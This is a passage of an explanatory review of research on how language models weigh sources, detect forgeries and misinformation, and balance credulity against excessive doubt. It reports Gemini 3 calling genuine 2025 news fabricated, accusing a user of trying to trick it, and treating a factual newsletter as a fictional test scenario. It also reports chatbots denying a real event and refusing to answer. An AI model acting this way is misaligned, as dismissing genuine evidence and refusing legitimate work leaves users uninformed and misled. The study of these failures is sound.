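A model examining a suspicious document can combine these methods by comparing dates, searching for copied passages, checking the document against genuine ones and looking up its authors. Doing all this for a whole training corpus would cost far more. Even at one cent per document, investigating a billion documents would cost $10 million.

Errors also matter more in a corpus than in a passage someone already suspects, because imitations are rarer there. The same problem limits hoax filters. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of genuine passages and 90% of imitations. If a user sees an even chance that a passage is an imitation, a positive result raises that chance to 90%. If only one passage in 1,000 is an imitation, a positive result raises the chance to just 0.9%.

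Developers could reduce both problems by starting with steps that require little computation per document, such as indexing the corpus, grouping copies and estimating dates by style. Dong and colleagues showed that software can also score sources across billions of pages. Developers could then reserve full investigations for documents that many others repeat or that fail an early test. They could also choose documents by subject, since a false claim about a disease may do more harm than one about flying saucers. Nobody seems to have tested such a sequence on a pretraining corpus.

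A developer could keep each document and store with it the estimated date, the likely original and the evidence about the source. The developer could then use this record to reduce the number of copies or to write training examples that explain the doubts. A wrong estimate would do less damage than a wrong deletion, and someone could correct it later.

Some judgments are hard to automate regardless of resources, such as whether a missing record counts against a document. Two sources may also agree because both repeat an old mistake that everyone in their field believed. Raja's test of independence checks for shared transmitters, related models and common sources, so it would miss this.

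Experts don't always settle such cases either. For the experiment, Raja assumed a human reviewer who never made a mistake. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether individual passages could plausibly have been written in 1914. Their verdicts agreed 79% of the time, even after discussing how to judge. The experts had particular trouble with attitudes, such as how much prejudice to expect from a writer of that year.

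## What tests show about how models weigh sources

A model may be able to carry out such checks when asked but not use them in an ordinary answer. Researchers have tested how models choose between sources that disagree, whether they spot a false statement in a document, whether they can tell where information came from, and how public chatbots answer questions about current falsehoods. Success at one of these tasks does not reliably predict success at the others. For example, the best models in one 2025 test nearly always followed an encyclopedia over an anonymous conspiratorial text when the two disagreed, but most of them repeated the anonymous text's claims when no other document answered the question.

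### Which source a model prefers

The name of a source can change which of two claims a model accepts, even when nothing else distinguishes them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this with fictional people, buildings, events and organisations. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory facts. They presented the facts in tables so that writing style couldn't influence the result. They also invented the sources, so a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about a real newspaper or agency.

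The researchers tested 13 models that anyone can download, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model chose between the two facts, first without any sources and then with a source named for each table. The researchers then calculated

shift = P(fact A | sources named) − P(fact A | no sources named)

Suppose a model chooses fact A over fact B with a probability of 50% when neither has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the shift is 15 percentage points in the agency's favour. The researchers showed every pair of tables in both orders because a table's position also affects the choice.

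The models ranked sources in largely the same way. Their combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title made little difference. Tables attributed to any kind of named source, even a social media user with a random username, did better than a table marked "No source available".

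These preferences would help a forger, because a forged memo would gain credibility from the office named on it, and an invented author would be more convincing than none. In training, by contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that citing well-known institutions made false documents no more convincing. But those documents all agreed with one another, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two otherwise equal claims using only the source names.

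A model's stated opinion of a source does not always match its behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preference they had acted on, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, they expressed the opposite preference.

The researchers also repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered". When the sources weren't named, this was the right choice, since nothing in the tables favoured either fact. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, and the highest average was 59%. Naming the sources usually changed these figures only slightly.

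### How repetition overturns the order

A weak source can defeat a strong one if its claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against social media users who gave a different fact, and varied how the second fact appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
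| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6 points | Government |

The models gave more weight to repetition than to additional witnesses, whereas a historian would give a claim more weight if a second independent witness supported it, but not if the same witness repeated it. A second witness made little difference to the models when the table appeared once, while a second copy of the table made a large difference even when it came from the same person. Repetition also increased the weight they gave to unattributed tables, and most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once.

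This matters for retrieval because a web search on a forgery may return several pages that copy one another. The experiment used only exact copies, so it doesn't show how strongly a model would respond to retellings in different words.

An instruction to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues finetuned the smallest Gemma 3 model in their test, with 4 billion weights, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The training penalty was

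loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, new with repetition)

D measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from the original model's. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. The effect of showing an unattributed table twice against a government one fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source over no source.

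Developers could get the same result in this experiment by deleting the duplicate table. Real search results are harder to clean up, because copies vary in wording and some sources that agree are independent. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether the trained model would still give proper weight to two independent accounts. They also did not let the models reason before answering, so models that reason through a conflict first might behave differently.

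### Using a document the model distrusts

A forged document often makes claims that no other source mentions, so a model has nothing to compare them with. *The SMeL Test* includes this situation, using documents that GPT-4o wrote about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to the forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no named author. The models under test received each document with its supposed source, along with several unrelated web pages and an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

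There were three tasks:

1. Only one document, an unreliable one, answered the question, and the model was expected to reply that it didn't know.
2. A reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable one's figure.
3. The model wrote a factual summary from a reliable document and an unreliable one, each with a fact that the other lacked. It had to leave out the unreliable document's fact.

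The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document had no author. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was in the style of the Britannica.

| Model | Only document with an answer | Contradicts the Britannica | Summary with the Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |
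| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |

OpenAI's o3 had the lowest error rate when the documents contradicted each other and the highest in the other two tasks. Contradiction seems to prompt a model to compare sources, and without it the model tends to use whatever the documents contain. The case of the Majestic 12 papers is more like the other two tasks, because ordinary histories of the Truman administration don't mention a secret saucer committee and so don't contradict the papers.

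The models could identify the better sources and, when asked, explain why they were better. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source" and included a plan to use the document only if another source supported it. No other source did, but the finished summary still named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program". The researchers often saw the model identify a bad source early in its reasoning and gradually stop taking the warning into account.

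Some of the failures are less serious than they appear from the figures. In the first task, the researchers counted any answer other than "I don't know" as an error, apparently even if the model warned that its source was poor. They also tested models on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a conflicting trivial detail into each. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of the pairs, nearly always by replying that it didn't know. In one case, the articles disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. The model recognised Reuters as more trustworthy but still declined to choose, which is defensible.

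The test also rewards trust that a forger could exploit. One of the documents it counts as reliable is a Britannica-style article on a national institute for disability with a budget of $11 billion. The institute doesn't exist, and Britannica never published the article. A model that noticed this and rejected both documents would lose marks in the second task. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes suspected the information was fictional. The test therefore measures whether a model acts on a source label, not whether it can detect a false one.

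### Spotting a false line in a genuine document

In other tests, models must find the falsehood themselves, as the hoax classifiers trained on Wikipedia articles had to. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the closest large test of a false claim inside an authentic-looking document in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account on the site HealthManagement, two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Another recommended dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.

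The researchers also used 140 public forum posts containing health myths and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. They asked each model to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information, and counted a claim as accepted if the model failed to flag it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which carries The Lancet's summary, gives the scale as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives it as nine models and more than a million prompts.

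ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, with neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 prompts, or 31.7%. The rate was about 46% for the hospital notes and 9% for the forum posts, even though the prompt told the models to look for errors. A model asked only to summarise a note would have less reason to question it.

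Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to the apparent authority of the source. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, went further in the Mount Sinai release, arguing that a claim's wording affects these models more than its accuracy. The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. The posts repeated popular myths that many websites refute, such as the medical use of rectal garlic. The physicians invented the false recommendations in the notes, so a model was less likely to have seen them refuted. Some of these recommendations, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test, were also close to sensible advice.

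The clinical scenarios also presented false claims in a medical setting, but models rarely accepted them, which is another reason for doubt. A better test of format would put the same false recommendation in a discharge note, a forum post and a short scenario.

Omar and colleagues got cleaner evidence by rewording each prompt around ten common fallacies while keeping the claims the same. An appeal to authority made models more likely to accept the false claim, both overall and in the hospital notes. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%, possibly because models have learned to associate phrases such as "everyone knows" with rumours.

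Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models finetuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. GPT-4o accepted the fewest, but it dates from 2024, and the strongest current models would probably accept fewer still.

Historians call a passage added to a genuine text an interpolation. The altered discharge notes are a modern example. The hospital, the patient's history and most of the advice are real, so a check of the source would find nothing wrong, and any method that judges a document as a whole would miss the false recommendation. A reader would have to examine the recommendations one at a time to find it, which is why Langlois and Seignobos told historians to judge each statement separately.

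### Grading reports without their chains

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on judging authenticity directly. Its 10,013 questions on Islamic knowledge include about 1,000 in which a model must grade a hadith, a report about Muhammad, as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. All the questions are in Arabic and have four possible answers, so random guessing would get 25% right.

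| Model | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.1% |
| Fanar-Sadiq (specialised in Islamic questions) | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.5% |

The scores look impressive, but the fabricated items make the test easier than it seems. They are not forged hadith. Abdelaal and colleagues took them from a set of Arabic poems, and in their published example the correct answer is "not a hadith". If these make up a quarter of the questions, a model that recognised all of them and guessed among the other three grades would score

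0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%

Nine of the 26 models scored below that. By the same reasoning, a model that recognised every poem would need to grade about 77% of the real hadith correctly to reach the top score of 82.9%.

Abdelaal and colleagues removed the isnad, or chain of transmitters, mainly to stop models from recognising a collection by the names in it. Hadith scholars relied heavily on the chain when they assigned the grades, so the models had to reproduce these judgments without much of the evidence behind them. They could still use three kinds of clue:

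- They may have memorised the report together with its published grade.
- The published example names the collection that the text supposedly comes from, and scholars consider some collections more reliable than others.
- The wording and content may resemble those of reports with a certain grade.

Memory is probably the most important of these. The best models also identified which of six collections a report came from more than 90% of the time, again without the chain, which suggests they know these texts well. Still, grading was the hardest of the four hadith tasks for 25 of the 26 models.

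The researchers also left out reports that appear in nearly identical form in different collections with different grades. This made the answers clearer, but it excluded the cases where the wording isn't enough and a scholar has to compare the chains of transmission. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well models remember experts' verdicts. That is useful when a user asks about a well-known text, but it doesn't show whether a model could grade a report that nobody had graded. To test that, researchers could give models the chains and biographical information about the transmitters, and include forgeries that scholars have exposed.

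### Telling where information came from

A model can discount a doubtful source only if it can still connect the information with that source. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested a simple version of this ability in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task adapted from experiments on human memory. Six downloadable models worked through a series of word pairs. For each pair, the model either received both words and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to make up the second. It then had to say whether the second word had come from the user or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

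When asked immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy for the user's words ranged from 48% to 100%, and most of the errors occurred when a model had not copied the word correctly.

The models did much worse when they completed a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about them. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Most models could hardly distinguish the two and tended to answer that a word had come from the user. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. In ordinary use, the same tendency could lead a model to attribute something it had made up to a document a user had supplied.

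After the delay, the models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong answers. Feedback after each answer sometimes made confidence an even worse guide to accuracy. With the shorter series, feedback improved Llama 3.3 70B's ability to identify the source, but when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one only about a third of the time, compared with half by chance. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B systematically swapped the two labels.

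These results concern single words within one conversation, all of which was still in the model's context. They don't measure whether a model remembers the source of a claim it learned in training, when it has no earlier text to check. That should be harder, unless developers have trained the model to connect claims with sources, as Khalifa and colleagues did with document identifiers. The six models are also small or medium-sized by current standards, so the strongest models may do better.

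### How public chatbots handle false stories

Public chatbots combine a model with a search tool and the developer's instructions, and they do better than the laboratory results might suggest. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions, each with access to the web.

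On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to reject the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. In one of the stories, Russia's supporters blamed Ukraine for an attack on a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot that received the question corrected the false premise.

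NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story in any way. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the first page of ordinary search results. The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, though, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most. Google objected to the method and called the questions "rare". It also argued that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

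One of the failures involved a forged video that imitated the French magazine Le Point and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had promoted it. Meta AI told the researchers that the claim came from "a report by French magazine Le Point" and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. It had therefore looked for support for the claim but accepted the forged origin, which a historian would have checked first. A search of the magazine's own articles could have given it reason to doubt the video.

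When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But in a separate test by NewsGuard, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about a petition against the same president by citing AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites.

Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better. This fits the SMeL results, in which models did not use all the information they had about their sources. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have cited them because little else was available.

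Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a NewsGuard report that chatbots gave false answers twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. During that year, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question.

Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots had the higher rate mainly because they often refused to answer, which leaves a user uninformed but doesn't repeat the false story.

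NPR's results are encouraging for falsehoods that journalists have already investigated. NewsGuard had fact-checked every story in the test, and the chatbots could search the web for corrections, so the test can't show how often they judged a source themselves rather than finding someone else's correction. An article in Lawfare warns that on topics with little coverage, even a few unreliable sources can strongly affect an answer. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, also found more inaccurate answers where reliable sources were scarce, as they were for bixonimania in 2024.

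Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. This supports keeping debunkings in a corpus even if developers remove the forgeries.

### What a test of forgeries would need

None of these tests was designed around forged leaks or historical forgeries. Most used something else that resembles a forgery in some respects:

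| Test | What it measures | Closest thing to a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Preference between kinds of source | An invented fact attributed to an invented agency |
| *The SMeL Test* | Whether a model acts on a source's reputation | A conspiratorial text with no author |
| Omar and colleagues | Detection of a false claim | A false line in a real hospital note |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | Knowledge of scholars' grades | A line of poetry presented as a hadith |
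| Ranjan and colleagues | Memory of origin within a conversation | None |
| NPR | Answers from a finished product | A video imitating a magazine |

Researchers could test this directly by giving models genuine and forged documents, all supposedly from the same office and period. They would ask separately whether each document is authentic and whether its claims are likely to be true, since a model could get one answer right and the other wrong. Famous forgeries such as the Protocols would mainly test memory, so historians would need to write new ones. They could plant different faults, such as an official title that didn't yet exist or a passage copied from a later book, to see which ones models notice.

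Tests need genuine documents as much as forged ones, especially authentic leaks with odd features. In NPR's test and the first SMeL task, every story or document deserved rejection, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A test with both kinds could measure how many forgeries a model accepts and how many genuine documents it wrongly rejects.

Researchers could then run the same test with web search on and off, and with and without a published debunking for the model to find. That would separate a model's own judgment from its ability to look up someone else's. The researchers would also have to keep the new forgeries off the public web, where crawlers could collect them as training data for later models.

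## How suspicious a model should be

A model that rejected every document would score perfectly on a test that contained only falsehoods, but in ordinary use it would also reject real leaks, warnings and news. All four views therefore have to balance accepting false documents against rejecting true ones, but they differ in how that balance is set. When developers delete a document or mark it as false, they choose once for every user. A model that learns which sources to trust gets its level of suspicion from its training text. A model that examines documents one at a time can adjust its suspicion for each, which helps only if the adjustments follow the evidence.

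### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a document is authentic, F the cost of acting on a forgery and G the cost of ignoring a genuine document. Acting on the document costs (1 − p)F on average and ignoring it costs pG, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + G)

Suppose an editor receives a leaked memo that accuses an official of a crime. If the editor thinks publishing a forgery would be nine times as bad as missing a true story, the editor should publish only if the memo is more than 90% likely to be genuine. Suppose instead that a hospital pharmacist receives a letter, apparently from a manufacturer, warning that a batch of medicine is contaminated. If using a contaminated batch would be nine times as bad as setting aside a good one, the pharmacist should set the batch aside if the chance of contamination is above 10%.

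If both documents have a 30% chance of being authentic, the editor should hold the story and the pharmacist should act on the letter. No single level of suspicion is right for a model that serves both of them. It can give them the same probability and let the stakes determine what to do. Often the best advice is to check first, for example by phoning the manufacturer.

Current models make both mistakes. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content, both before and after it published corrections. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, put one invented news article among five passages that models used to forecast stock returns. The models gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of their forecasts and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%.

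### Jean Hardouin's doubts

The French Jesuit Jean Hardouin (1646–1729) shows where too much suspicion can lead. He was a respected scholar who had published editions of Pliny's *Natural History* and other ancient works. According to History Today's *Forgeries, Fakes, and Phantom Time*, he began in August 1690 to suspect the works of several Church Fathers, the early Christian theologians, because their dates didn't fit his evidence from ancient coins and the authorship of some texts looked doubtful. By May 1692 he had decided that everything was fake.

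Hardouin came to believe that monks had forged almost every book supposedly written before about 1300, including the Gospels and nearly all Greek and Latin literature. The New York Society Library's *Jean Hardouin (1646-1729)* lists the few classical works he accepted as genuine, among them Homer, Herodotus, Cicero and Virgil's *Georgics*.

He began with sound observations that some texts circulate under the wrong Church Father's name and that ancient dates conflict. But genuine old texts have such faults too, because authors misremember and copyists make errors, so each fault is only modest evidence of forgery. His alternative explanation was also very improbable from the start, because the monks would have had to invent thousands of works in many styles and make them refer to one another.

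The theory also left Hardouin little way to test it. He had rejected nearly everything, so he had only a handful of books left for the kind of comparison Mabillon made. And he could dismiss any text that contradicted him as another forgery, much as defenders of the Majestic 12 papers dismiss official denials.

Few critics have gone as far as Hardouin, but milder forms of the mistake are common, such as Papenbroek's rule about old charters.

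Readers may mistake genuine old prose for a fake more often now that they know machines can imitate it. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. They then gave two literary scholars 20 paragraphs, half genuine and half written by the model, and asked who had written each. In 9 of their 20 judgments on genuine paragraphs, the scholars attributed the text to the model. One rejected a passage by Dickens because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which he took for a phrase from the 1990s, although writers were already using it in the nineteenth century.

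The other scholar caught all ten machine-written paragraphs, but he also rejected four or five of the ten genuine ones, including a passage by Trollope that he called "bad writing mimicking a known cadence".

Grigorian and Yaghoobian describe the result as a crisis of authenticity. That is a lot to conclude from two readers, who knew that a machine had written some of the passages and so had reason to look for them. Still, the Dickens case shows why a critic should check a supposed anachronism against dated texts before relying on it.

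### True events that chatbots denied

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York, The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that day. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's account of the test, which used the free, default version of each service.

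Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might have confused the user. Perplexity also got the story wrong, while Claude and Gemini got it right.

Wired's question had the same form as the leading questions in NPR's test, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Both assume a surprising event that a model could not have learned about in training. A chatbot that rejects every such assumption will do well on NPR's questions and fail on Wired's. A model needs current evidence to tell the two cases apart, and without it should reply that it can't confirm the event.

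Google's Gemini 3 went further and dismissed the evidence itself. During early testing, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and showed it news articles and images from that year. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model called the material fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that its training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The model accepted the date once it could look up current information.

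A writer of a factual newsletter had a similar experience when using Gemini 3 Pro to edit it. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" because the text was set in 2025.

These individual cases don't show how often models make the mistake, but the reasoning behind them is clearly wrong. People go on using a model for months or years after its training data ends. Every genuine document about current events will therefore have a date that the model has never seen in a factual text. Forged ones will too, so the date is no evidence either way.

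Models can also be too suspicious of particular kinds of genuine writing. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to judge real articles from a single collection. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling stories fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for political and crime reporting, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

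Rewriting the entertainment stories in a plainer news style made little difference, so the models weren't reacting only to tone. In a sample of the errors, Lai found models treating any claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. Yet gossip outlets sometimes publish true stories first, as when the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

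Refusing to reach a conclusion can be another form of excessive doubt. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake news detection, describes a false claim that negotiators had discussed a specific demand. The official minutes contradicted the claim, but GPT-5.2 called it "ambiguous" because nothing in the evidence explicitly denied it. Hardly any forged claim could be disproved by that standard, since real records seldom mention things that didn't happen.

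### Impossible statistics

A model might avoid both mistakes by examining the evidence more closely. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models do this when sources disagree. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers focused on chats in which an analyst disagreed with everyone else, and they varied the support for the analyst's estimate.

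In one version the analyst gave only a number. In another the analyst also described a sensible method and reported valid statistics. A third version kept the same method but contained statistics that could not be right. For instance, the analyst reported that 75% of customers stayed, based on a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval is the range of values that random sampling error leaves plausible, and for this sample it should extend on each side by about

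1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The reported interval extends by only 0.03 points. To achieve that, the analyst would have needed a sample of about 8 million.

When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time. Between 7% and 36% of the time, they chose the analyst who gave only a number.

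Much of this difference comes from the method rather than the statistics. The bare estimate had neither, and when the analyst described the method but gave no statistics, the models chose that source 62% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did discount the impossible statistics somewhat, choosing the analyst 84% of the time with them and 97% with no statistics.

The models' own estimates isolate the effect of the statistics better. Pradhan and Goley measured

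reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

A reliance of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one conversation, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, again with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, then settled on 52–55%, which is a reliance of 0.8 to 0.9. Across the experiment, adding impossible statistics to the method raised the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

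The researchers also showed the models each claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. How often they found the real flaw depended on the subject. They identified the narrow confidence interval in at least 95% of reviews, but an impossible result in an advertising experiment in at most 23%. When a model objects to everything, a user who sees only the objection can't tell whether it identifies a real flaw.

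### What instructions to check can do

In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, telling models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Telling them to verify that the statistics were consistent made all six models rely less on impossible statistics, but also less on valid ones.

They then gave the models a checklist of the exact faults to look for. The table shows how much the models relied on the analyst before and after.

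| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, but that description fits the checklist less well than the general instruction to verify. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in every model, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5. But three models also trusted honest evidence less, and two relied more on the impossible statistics than before. A user would also have to know the likely fault in advance to write such a checklist.

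One proposed explanation for why models fail to check published statistics is that these are nearly always consistent, so a model gains little in training by checking them. The vocabulary of careful analysis, by contrast, is usually a sign that a document is reliable.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a different kind of instruction. The instruction described persuasive tactics common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded models that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false. The models, answering as simulated American adults, then rated how believable true and false claims were from 1 to 7.

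With both parts of the briefing, GPT-4o-mini's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and its rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The reminder mattered a great deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only the list of tactics, that model became more suspicious and worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its rating of false claims didn't fall.

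In an experiment with 749 people, the full briefing left belief in true claims unchanged, but the average improvement in telling true from false was too small to be statistically significant. Both models are also old by current standards, and GPT-4o wrote all the false claims. The results still suggest that instructions listing the warning signs of forgery should include a reminder that genuine documents often have them too.

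### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a model is too suspicious depends on how its stated probabilities compare with the facts. A model is calibrated if, among all the documents it gives a 70% chance of being authentic, 70% really are. A common measure of the quality of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

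Here pᵢ is the stated probability that document i is authentic, and yᵢ is 1 if the document is authentic and 0 if forged. Lower scores are better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities, so it has no reason to exaggerate in either direction.

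Suppose that 60 of 100 documents are authentic. A credulous model that gives every document 95% scores

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.36

A suspicious model that gives every document a 5% chance of being genuine scores about 0.54. A model that always gives 60% scores 0.24 and is perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a user judge a doubtful letter, because it gives every document the same probability.

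A useful test must therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate authentic documents from forged ones. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen authentic document gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen forged one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose another model sorts the 100 documents into a group of 60, of which 54 are authentic, and a group of 40, of which 6 are authentic. The table compares the constant forecasts with those of two models that sort the documents this way.

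| Stated probabilities | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every document | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 5% for every document | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every document | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the first group, 15% for the second | 0.105 | 0.875 |
| 45% for the first group, 1% for the second | 0.23 | 0.875 |

The last two models separate the documents equally well, but the one in the bottom row is so suspicious that its Brier score is hardly better than that of a model that can't separate them at all. Its fault is much easier to fix, though, because a developer could raise its probabilities without teaching it anything new about forgeries.

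Zhang and Stadie found something close to this pattern in real models. They showed four models news passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented passages and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

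The models could evidently rank the passages well, but they were far too quick to call them fabricated. The events were too recent for any of the models to have learned about them, so they couldn't check the news from memory. The hint helped because it gave them the number of fakes to expect, which nobody can supply in ordinary use. If one passage in 100 were fabricated, about 98% of the passages these models called fabricated would be genuine.

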